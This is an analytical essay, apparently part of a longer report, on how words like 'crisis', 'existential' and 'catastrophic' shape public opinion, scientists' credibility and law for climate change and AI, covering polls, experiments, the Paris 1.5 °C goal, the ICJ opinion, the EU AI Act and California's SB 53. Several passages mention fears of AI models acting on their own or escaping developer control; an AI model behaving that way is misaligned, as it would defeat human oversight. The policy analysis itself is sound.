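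A larger experiment also gives little reason to expect stronger terms to help. In *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to one of five terms. The National Observer (2024) reported that about 70% of those given "climate change" were concerned about it, compared with 65% for "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" and 48% for "climate justice". The researchers recommend familiar terms because people may respond less to unfamiliar ones. Another possible reason for the lower figures is that "climate crisis" implies there is a crisis, so someone who worries about climate change but dislikes the label might say they are not concerned.

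None of these terms names a level of severity, so the experiments don't show what effect "existential" would have. They do suggest that changing only one word in a message makes little difference.

### Does it help if scientists call it a crisis?

Strong wording may need an authority behind it. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. A second group also read that 88% agree climate change is a crisis, a figure from Nature's survey of IPCC authors. A control group read neither.

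The table gives the effects of the 97% message in standard deviations. Its last column converts them into the chance that a randomly chosen reader of the message would score higher than a randomly chosen member of the control group. If the message had no effect, that chance would be 50%.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message | Chance that the reader scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 63% |
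| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52–53% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | About 50% |

The message corrected a factual mistake but barely changed how worried people were. Adding that scientists see a crisis had no further effect on their worry, support for action or belief that climate change is a crisis.

The most likely explanation is that participants' estimates of the 88% figure were already close. Before reading anything, they underestimated the 97% agreement by 12 percentage points on average, but the 88% agreement by only 4. Fewer than half underestimated the 88% figure at all, and the German participants slightly overestimated it. The samples were also unusually educated, with 68% holding a university degree. A public that had never heard scientists call climate change a crisis might respond more strongly,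 but such a public would be hard to find now.

### Did the warnings of 2026 make people more afraid of AI?

AI is a newer subject, so warnings could have more effect. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made existential harm seem somewhat more plausible. It is harder to establish whether the much louder warnings of September 2026 changed public opinion, although pollsters soon asked about it.

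Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September, about a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival.

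The pollsters behind these results asked about something different from YouGov, in whose 2025 poll only 16% of Americans chose AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The gap between the results is therefore not evidence that fear of AI more than quadrupled within about a year.

| Poll | What people responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2025 | Up to three likely causes of human extinction, from a list | 16% chose AI |
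| Jain, 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% said it was |
| Common Dreams, September 2026 | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The percentages are generally higher when the question asks people to commit to less. Quinnipiac asked only whether people were concerned that something "could potentially" happen, so a person who put the chance at 1% could truthfully say yes. Of the 73% who were concerned, slightly more than half (38% of the sample) were "very" concerned and the rest "somewhat".

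The Quinnipiac question also doesn't specify who or what would do the harm. When the pollsters asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments rather than the loss of control that Coxon and his former colleagues warned about. The CBS question does specify that the models act on their own, but it doesn't mention extinction.

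In March and again in September, Quinnipiac asked a milder question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% said more harm, little different from March. So the September warnings don't seem to have made people more negative about AI in general, though they could have increased fear of extinction without affecting views about daily life.

Older polls also suggest that concern was already widespread. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls between 2023 and 2025 said they were concerned about losing control of AI, close to the 63% in September 2026. The questions and countries varied here too, so the comparison is rough, but it fits steady concern at least as well as a sudden rise.

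### Do gloomy messages make people act?

People can worry about a danger without doing anything about it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) measured both belief and several kinds of action. They tested 11 methods of persuasion from behavioural scientists on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant received one of the methods or, in the control group, read a passage of literature. One method was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

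Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about how much eating less meat and dairy could cut emissions. Finally, they could choose to do a tedious task, which was to search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight pages.

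The gloomy message made people 12.1% more willing to share the fact, with a 94% probability that the true effect lay between 9.8% and 14.6%. No other method increased sharing as much. The largest gain in belief was 2.3%, from a method that made climate change feel closer, and the largest gain in policy support was 2.6%, from asking people to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future.

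On the tree task, however, the gloomy message appeared to reduce the number of pages people completed. It also appeared to lower support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate. Sceptics who read it became more willing to share climate information but less supportive of climate policy, so a campaigner who counted only shares would have wrongly concluded that the message worked on them.

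The tree result is weaker evidence than it seems. The methods that reduced planting also took the longest, so people may have planted fewer trees because they wanted to finish the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the methods increased planting, but the gloomy message was not one of them. About half of the control group completed all eight pages anyway, so no message could have made such people do more. That limit may partly explain why no method increased planting before the adjustment, but it can't explain why some reduced it.

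Vlasceanu and colleagues also consider a more troubling explanation: people who have just read how terrible climate change is may find planting a few trees pointless. Their data can't distinguish this explanation from impatience. In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results, and neither group accurately predicted the effects on the tree task.

Planting trees is also only one kind of action. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 ways to encourage public, political and financial advocacy among 31,324 US residents. In one, participants wrote about protecting the environment for patriotic reasons. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) credits the positive approaches with getting people to act together. This finding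 fits the tree result better than the sharing result, although a message can be positive and honest about severe danger.

### Which warnings about AI would make people sign a petition?

Trippenbach and colleagues asked a similar question about AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

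Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract's claim that it did worst "across all demographics" is stronger than these results support.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people can't rate everything highly, but it shows only their relative strength. Suppose four messages would lead 40%, 38%, 36% and 34% of people to sign a petition. The last would rank bottom although it was nearly as effective as the first. If none of them would lead anyone to sign, one would still rank top. The survey also recorded what people expected to do, not what they did, and it didn't measure trust in the people giving the warnings.

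Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can lower the average a lot. In the mental health theme, this was a message about AI as a therapist. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Trippenbach and colleagues call for more testing, acknowledging that a better-written warning about extinction might also do better.

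The paper's four authors are not neutral. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which does research to find audiences it can mobilise on AI risk, and the authors state openly that the paper is meant to build public demand for regulation. They had also argued against extinction messages on psychological grounds before describing the test, and they present its result as confirmation. But they believe the existential risk is real and want policies that reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail.

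They suggest three reasons for the result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They concede they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these in the case of AI. The first is the least convincing, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death but did better than those about existential risk. The third fits more of the evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion. Everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many viewers remembered bombed cities, but nobody has seen an AI take over.

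Their remedy is to campaign on jobs and children and hope that the resulting laws, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, will also reduce the risk of extinction. This could work where one law serves both purposes, but they admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about a superintelligence. A warning that wins fewer supporters could still be worth giving if no other warning leads people to ask for the right policy.

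### Forecasts with expiry dates

A speaker who exaggerates may get attention now and lose credibility later. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, argue that this has happened with climate change. They collected 79 forecasts of climate-related apocalypse, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted event. Some forecasters set a new date when the old one had passed. The future King Charles III did so when he repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, where both researchers work.

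The summary adds that the apocalypse is always about 20 years away. The 11 forecasts made before 2000 looked ahead 22 years on average, and the 68 made later looked ahead 21. Individual forecasts varied a good deal. At least 37 of the later ones must have expired by the end of 2020, even if all 11 early ones had too, so those 37 can't have looked ahead more than about 20 years. Others must have looked much further ahead to bring the average up to 21.

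People can reasonably trust a forecaster less after a failure. Suppose careful forecasters are wrong 20% of the time and careless ones are wrong 80% of the time, and a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be either. After one failed forecast, the listener should think there is a 20% chance that the forecaster is careful. After two, the chance is about 6%.

But this applies to the person who made the forecast, and the public may blame someone else. In Rode and Fischbeck's collection, 81% of scientists' forecasts mentioned uncertainty, compared with fewer than half of other people's. Hedging protects scientists from being wrong, but forecasts that mentioned no uncertainty were easier to find online. So the public probably hears most from overconfident non-scientists, and climate scientists may lose credibility because of predictions they never made.

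Rode and Fischbeck measured how visible the forecasts were. Their claim that failed forecasts undermine trust in climate science rests on a plausible analogy with the boy who cried wolf, but they did not ask anyone who had heard a failed forecast whether it had lowered their trust in scientists.

Some of the "failures" are also hard to score. A deadline for acting can pass without any visible disaster because the damage comes later, as with the IPCC's 2030 milestone for halving emissions. Rode also points out that truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure". Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction, so survivors would see a long run of failures whether the danger had been small or large. This defence doesn't cover lesser disasters, such as ecosystems collapsing by a forecast date, because plenty of people would be alive to notice them.

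### What listeners conclude about the speaker

Experiments that measure credibility directly have found mostly small effects. In Feldman and Hart's study, people found news that used "climate emergency" less credible and less newsworthy than news that used "climate change". The New Statesman and Grist both describe the loss of credibility as slight, and it applied to the news, not to scientists. Even so, Feldman doesn't think journalists need to avoid the phrase.

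Trust in climate scientists may depend more on what they ask for than on how alarming they sound. *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for a large American experiment on this trust, cites a 2020 study by Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they do. Warnings about severity nearly always come with such a request, so when a scientist loses trust after giving a warning, the cause may be a proposed tax rather than the word "catastrophe". The plan also cites evidence that admitting the limits of one's knowledge can increase trust. Stating uncertainty seems to help on average, though some studies found the opposite.

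Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate. At each level, participants rated their own belief and how skilled and how biased the scientists were. In the control group, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised the agreeing scientists' perceived skill by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11.

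That combination makes sense. Scientists would nearly all agree if they were good at finding the truth, but also if they were all repeating the same line, so their agreement is evidence for both.

Belief fell for 54% of participants when agreement rose from 97% to 99%, but this is weak evidence that too much agreement looks suspicious. If the two-point increase made no real difference, random variation in people's ratings would make about half of them go down. Belief fell for 42% of participants even when agreement rose from 50% to 75%.

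Orchinik and colleagues tested the effect of agreement among scientists, not the severity of their warnings, but listeners might reason about extreme warnings in the same way. When a scientist says that civilization may collapse, they might infer that the scientist knows something frightening or has an ulterior motive, depending partly on what else they know about the scientist. In the same experiment, a paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points and the perceived skill of the agreeing scientists by about 2. A paragraph on the institutional checks against bias probably raised perceived skill too, but neither paragraph reduced perceived bias much.

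Some of the people warning about AI run the companies that build it, and most Americans don't trust them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival. The two shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must both distrust these leaders and share a fear that several of them have voiced. Distrusting a speaker evidently doesn't stop people from worrying about the same danger. It may add to the worry, since a dangerous technology is more frightening when people you distrust control it.

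### Failed forecasts or party loyalty?

If Rode and Fischbeck are right, climate scientists could keep the public's trust by choosing their words more carefully. A rival explanation is that people's trust in climate scientists depends mainly on their own politics, so the wording matters little.

The rival account has strong evidence about who distrusts scientists. *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology* analyses answers from 10,641 people in 26 countries and finds that trust was generally high but lower among people further to the right. *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, reports that the divide was sharpest in wealthier democracies and English-speaking countries. The IPCC issues the same reports to every country, so its wording can't easily explain why the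 divide is wider in some countries than in others, but local politicians and newspapers could.

The gap is not enormous, though. PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* gives average trust in scientists, on a scale from 1 to 7, as 4.93 among the most conservative Americans and 5.75 among the most liberal, both above the midpoint. In the same study, none of the messages researchers tailored to conservatives raised their trust, which is what one would expect if wording matters little.

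Other results show that people respond to what they read as well as to their politics and background. In the 27-country test, messages about scientific agreement did more to correct the views of right-leaning people and of people with low trust in climate scientists, whose views were less accurate to begin with. Orchinik and colleagues found that changes in people's opinions of the scientists explained 12% of the variation in how their beliefs changed, compared with 7% for demographic traits and earlier trust in university scientists, though both figures are low.

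*Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) compared trust in the two groups across 68 countries. The megastudy's planners cite it as evidence that people trust climate scientists less than scientists in general. People may trust them less because their forecasts are more frightening or because their subject is more political. Another 2026 plan, also titled *Preregistration*, proposes a third explanation, that people distrust scientists when they feel shut out of science.

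Politics seems to explain more of the distrust than wording does. But both can contribute, because people who already distrust scientists can quote a failed forecast. Trump used the retirement of RCP8.5 and the Gates memo this way, though neither was a failed forecast. Extreme claims may therefore do most of their damage by helping opponents persuade undecided people. An experiment in which participants read a few tweets and answer questions minutes later would not detect this.

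The planned American megastudy should provide better evidence. Its organisers chose 20 texts and exercises from more than 100 proposals. One is a news article showing that even old climate models predicted global warming well. If a good forecasting record raises trust, a bad one could plausibly lower it. Another of the 20 features a former Republican congressman who changed his mind about climate change, which should help if party loyalty is the main obstacle. The researchers will question some participants again a week later to see whether the effects last. They had collected no data when they registered the plan in April 2026. None of the 20 texts and exercises is designed to compare milder and stronger warnings.

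A direct test would follow the same people before and after a dated warning expires. Two well-known warnings, the climate slogan's "12 years" and Coxon's "end of the decade", both expire in about 2030. Researchers could ask people now whether they have heard each warning, which party they support and how much they trust climate scientists and AI researchers, then ask them again in 2031. If trust fell mainly among people who remembered the dates, whatever their party, that would be the evidence Rode and Fischbeck lacked.

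## Which wording reached law and policy?

A warning that officials write into a treaty, statute or court opinion can have lasting effects without changing many minds. Politicians and judges have called both climate change and AI threats to survival, but the duties they impose are usually tied to a milder word, a number or a technical threshold.

### "Dangerous", without a number

In 1987 the US Senate's foreign relations committee called global warming "a potential environmental disaster on a scale only exceeded by nuclear war". Oppenheimer and Petsonk quote the committee in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, their history of the 1992 UN climate convention. The Toronto conference made almost the same comparison in 1988. The law Congress passed in 1987 was much milder. It set a national policy of slowing the build-up of greenhouse gases and eventually stabilising them, and instructed the Environmental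 Protection Agency to study how.

Governments took about three years to settle the wording of the convention. At a conference in Noordwijk in 1989, the Dutch government proposed keeping climate change within "tolerable limits", relying partly on experts who thought forests and coastlines could cope with warming of about 0.1 °C per decade. By the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva a year later, the aim was to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference" with the climate. Oppenheimer and Petsonk, who interviewed people involved, credit the Austrian delegation with the change. Its members had worked on the ozone treaties, which set no long-term limit on atmospheric concentrations, and wanted the climate treaty to set one.

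Article 2 of the convention made preventing dangerous interference with the climate its "ultimate objective", but the negotiators set no figure for what counted as dangerous. The IPCC thought that defining "dangerous" was outside its legal role, so it sorted the possible harms into five "reasons for concern". IPCC (2007) explained that science can estimate the impacts, but policymakers must judge which ones are serious enough to count as dangerous.

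At first, industrialised countries only had to "aim at" returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In the mid-1990s, governments reviewed this promise against the convention's objective of preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate and found it inadequate. They then negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, which bound industrialised countries to emissions averaging about 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. The word "dangerous" had some effect here, because it gave the reviewers a standard for judging voluntary promises. But Oppenheimer and Petsonk conclude that negotiators chose the Kyoto figures mainly because they were politically and economically feasible.

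### How small islands won 1.5 °C

Pacific island governments, which have the most literal claim to face an existential threat, tried two ways of getting that threat written into official texts. *Leading from the Frontline* (Morgan, Carter and Manoa, 2024), a history of Pacific climate diplomacy, describes both.

Small island states tried to have the UN treat climate change as a security issue. In 2007 Papua New Guinea's ambassador told the Security Council that climate change threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations. China, Russia and the United States replied that the council was the wrong place to discuss it. Two years later the islands persuaded the General Assembly to adopt a resolution with more than 100 co-sponsors. It mentioned only "possible security implications" and led to a report. In the terms of securitization theory, the audience, here the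 UN's member states, accepted a weaker version of the threat but none of the emergency measures.

The islands had more success with a numerical limit on warming. In 2008 the Alliance of Small Island States commissioned research from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which found that 2 °C of warming would be devastating for them. The islands began to demand a limit of 1.5 °C, with the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". More than 100 countries supported this limit by the end of the Copenhagen summit in 2009, but the summit's accord named 2 °C.

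In 2010 governments agreed to review whether the goal should be stricter. The resulting expert report of May 2015 warned of "high" risks at 2 °C, including crop failures and floods, according to Scientific American's *Has the Original U.N. Climate Goal Been Forgotten?* Ronny Jumeau, an ambassador from the Seychelles, said small islands needed 1.5 °C "for their survival".

In 2015 Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, met secretly with ministers from rich and poor countries to agree on positions for the Paris summit. During the summit the group grew to almost 100 countries, including the United States and Brazil. Climate Analytics (2015) reported that some 114 governments backed a 1.5 °C limit halfway through the summit, despite objections from Saudi Arabia. The Paris Agreement set a goal of keeping warming "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C.

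This is probably the best-documented case of an argument about survival changing an official text. The islands proposed the number before other governments accepted it, and Morgan and colleagues interviewed many of the negotiators. Barack Obama later said there would have been no agreement without the island nations, though he was speaking to their leaders and had reason to be generous.

The islands had made the same argument about survival, with the same slogan, in Copenhagen and lost, so the argument alone can't explain why they succeeded in 2015. By then the United States and China were cooperating, and de Brum had built a coalition that crossed the usual divide between rich and poor countries. Negotiators had also replaced binding targets with pledges that each country set for itself, so accepting a stricter goal did not commit anyone to a particular cut. The threat to the islands gave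 them a specific number to demand and the moral standing to demand it, but other governments probably agreed because the goal had become easier to accept.

Scientists took up the 1.5°C target after diplomats did. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) traces it to political negotiations and describes how the IPCC then endorsed it by producing its 2018 special report. Campaigners drew the slogan "12 years left" from that report, so the slogan goes back to a limit that island governments had demanded in order to survive.

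### What followed a declaration of emergency

Local governments adopted strong wording much faster. The council of Darebin, in Melbourne, declared the world's first climate emergency in December 2016, and more than 2,300 declarations have followed. IGov, a research project at the University of Exeter, studied 237 British councils that had declared climate emergencies and found that public pressure, including from Extinction Rebellion groups, drove the trend.

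A British council that declares a climate emergency gains no new powers or money. IEMA's *Local authorities and climate action* notes that councils have no clear legal duty to tackle climate change, whether or not they have declared an emergency. The Environmental Law Foundation, a charity, reviewed 376 local authorities and found that about 79% had made a declaration. Many aimed for net zero emissions by 2030. Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric* reports that the charity found good examples of action but said councils needed to give the target much more weight in their decisions. The charity also complained of a lack of funding and guidance from central government.

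*What next for local government climate emergency declarations* draws on interviews with people in London who had worked on declarations. They saw a declaration as a statement of intent, a political gesture and a way to prompt local action, often all at once. The researchers argue that this makes a council seem responsible for cutting emissions and leaves little room to ask whether local action is on the right scale for the problem.

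A study of 39 councils in Victoria, Australia, reached a similar conclusion. *Beyond the words*, a summary on the Climate Emergency Declaration campaign's website, accepts that declarations matter only if "truly transformative action" follows. The campaigners want more declarations, so they had no reason to exaggerate this criticism.

Neither the London interviews nor the Victorian study can show how much a declaration changed, because both covered places that had made one. A council that worries about the climate is more likely both to declare an emergency and to insulate its buildings. To separate the effect of the declaration from the effect of the worry, researchers would have to compare that council with an equally worried one that made no declaration, and few such councils may be left in Britain.

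Securitization theorists would expect talk of an emergency to bring exceptional measures. University of Sheffield researchers reviewed earlier studies and found that the feared limits on freedom and political debate had not appeared, according to the university's *Climate emergencies*. They also found that declarations can focus public attention and build support for action. The lack of abuses is only mildly reassuring, since most of the bodies making declarations are councils with little power to restrict anyone's freedom. In December 2020 Guterres asked national governments to declare an emergency too, and to keep it in force until the world reached net zero, which could take decades.

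### "Existential" at the International Court of Justice

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. The General Assembly had asked what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they cause significant harm. After describing melting ice, floods, heat and the loss of species, the judges conclude that these consequences "underscore the urgent and existential threat posed by climate change". Near the end they call the matter "an existential problem of planetary proportions that imperils all forms of life".

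In the earlier passage, the judges don't specify whose existence is at stake, though they had just noted that some governments feared for "the very existence of their State". The later passage covers all living things. That goes further than the judges' primary source, the IPCC, whose 2022 summary applies "existential" only to some small islands and low-lying coasts. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* reports that the judges had met the panel's chair and eight other climate scientists in private in November 2024.

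But the court's formal answers never use the word "existential." They require states to act with due diligence to prevent "significant harm" to the environment, which can include damage far short of catastrophe. A state that breaches its climate obligations commits an internationally wrongful act and may owe reparation if there is a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the act and the injury. None of these duties depends on the court's two passages about an existential threat.

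The 1.5 °C figure from the Paris Agreement had much more effect. The court treats it as the "agreed primary temperature goal" because governments resolved at later summits to pursue it, and holds that national pledges must be capable of contributing adequately to that goal. In 1992, negotiators had set the aim of preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining the word. Thirty-three years later, the court describes the Paris temperature goals as an "important concretization" of that aim.

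The judges also declined to use the scale of the danger to claim special authority. They wrote that international law has an "important but ultimately limited role" and that a full solution needs science, economics and a change in people's habits. Unlike the speakers in securitization theory, they used the phrase while stressing the limits of their own power. Their opinion isn't binding, but lawyers will cite it.

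According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the court found in its opinion that a state which loses one of its constituent elements does not necessarily cease to be a state. This complicates the oldest claim of an existential threat from climate change, Gayoom's 1987 fear that the Maldives would die. The Maldives could lose its territory and still exist in law, which could help its citizens keep a voice in international affairs but would not give them back the country they had lived in.

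### "Catastrophic" at Bletchley, "systemic" in Brussels

The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement about AI to the European Parliament in September 2023. Her speech was not binding, and the agreements that governments signed did not include the word "extinction". That November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, adopted the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It does not use the word "existential" either, and it sets no threshold for "catastrophic". The signatories promised to cooperate on research and policy.

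The 2022 US law that led to RAND's assessment uses the word "existential", but Congress passed it before the extinction statement was published. The law required officials to study such risks, and it did not restrict anyone who might cause them.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses "systemic risk", which belongs to no severity tier. In the Act, the term means the risk that the most capable general-purpose models will cause widespread harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This harm could range from discrimination to the loss of control over an AI. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Its developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU had already used the phrase for very large online platforms in its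 Digital Services Act of 2022, so officials did not have to take it from the AI debate.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI and argue that the narrative of catastrophe is already "materializing in policy decisions". One of their examples is von der Leyen's speech. But committees of the European Parliament had voted for duties on the makers of general-purpose models on 11 May 2023, 19 days before the extinction statement appeared.

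Their example of Bengio is stronger. In October 2024 he became chair of one of the groups drafting the code of practice that helps companies comply with the Act. The finished code names loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess. Bengio had signed the extinction statement and was in a position to influence the text, but only the drafts and minutes could show whether he was the reason the code includes loss of control.

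Bareis and colleagues' weakest example is the Trump administration. They write that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. But Andreessen wrote a manifesto for faster technological progress. Vance may have heard the warnings about existential risk, but he hardly adopted them, since he told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

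### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The clearest link between the extinction statement and legislation is a California bill, SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, helped draft the bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to test them for safety, made companies liable for severe harm and created an oversight board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost and ignored how people would use them.

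Newsom then convened a group of experts. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #63*. The newsletter calls the next bill, SB 53, a "weaker sequel". Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

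SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits this to incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

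| Source | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million for some kinds of harm |
| SB 53, earlier draft | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| SB 53, as signed | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| MIT's survey of experts | Catastrophic outcome | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion |
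| Kemp and colleagues | Global decimation | About 800 million killed | None |
| Kemp and colleagues | Global catastrophe | About 2 billion killed | None |

The thresholds in the Californian bills are far below the collapse of civilization. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and a billion dollars is roughly a hundred-thousandth of annual world output. Kemp and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe is about 40 million times as many deaths as 50. Serious injuries alone can meet the threshold in SB 53.

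Anything that killed a billion people would also exceed the low threshold, so the threshold doesn't show that legislators were thinking only of small disasters. But the definition could miss some of the outcomes people fear from AI. It covers only single incidents, so it leaves out the slow accumulation of harms that Kasirzadeh describes. The risk of a model permanently escaping human control would also not be legally "catastrophic" unless the escape threatened enough injuries or property damage.

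Companies do not have to wait for a disaster before the law applies to them. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's figure. They must do the following:

- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model
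- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger

Nothing on this list forbids a company from releasing a model it considers dangerous. The legislature noted that the major developers already published such plans voluntarily, so for them the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

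The bill's definition of "catastrophic" broadened while the duties it imposed became lighter. An earlier draft set the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and required independent audits from 2030. Later amendments dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

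### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security", but the center's instructions emphasised risks to national security. Officials in both countries now presented AI more as a danger to the nation than to humanity.

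The British institute kept much the same interests after it changed its name. That July it launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund to make AI systems "operate according to our goals". Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, quote its warning that today's methods for controlling AI are probably insufficient for future systems, which expresses the worry behind the extinction statement in milder words.

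Trump's language changed more than once in the autumn of 2026. On 10 September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, he told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction and put the American lead over China at about a year, Constantin reports. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

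Trump had stopped dismissing the danger, but he had not accepted the researchers' description of it. He still judged AI policy by the race with China, and he put an intelligence official in charge of the task force. His statements in November did not commit him to any particular rule.

### Did the warnings cause the policies?

Trump's change of tone followed several events that could each explain it, including Coxon's warning and the September polls that found widespread worry about AI. On 3 November, the day of the congressional elections, voters also sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Capital B reported that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A president facing those voters might have softened his tone even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The dates alone don't show which of these causes mattered, and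 only people close to the decision could say.

The release of ChatGPT explains the timing of AI policy as a whole better than the extinction statement does. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had paid little attention to general-purpose models, which lawmakers could not ignore after ChatGPT. But the release doesn't explain why officials chose to regulate particular harms. Legislators impressed by a chatbot could have written rules only about cheating, copyright and jobs, but SB 53 covers models that escape their developers' control, a danger the people behind the extinction statement had been warning about. Visible accidents can't explain that choice either, since no frontier model had caused anything close to 50 deaths when the bill passed.

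The evidence of influence is therefore best where the same people promoted the wording and worked on the legislation, as with the Center for AI Safety and SB 1047. But an organisation can draft a bill without persuading legislators that extinction is likely. SB 53's findings and definitions contain neither "extinction" nor "existential". CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union, a large trade union, as a supporter alongside groups that fear AI could go rogue. The milder word "catastrophic" probably made that alliance easier.

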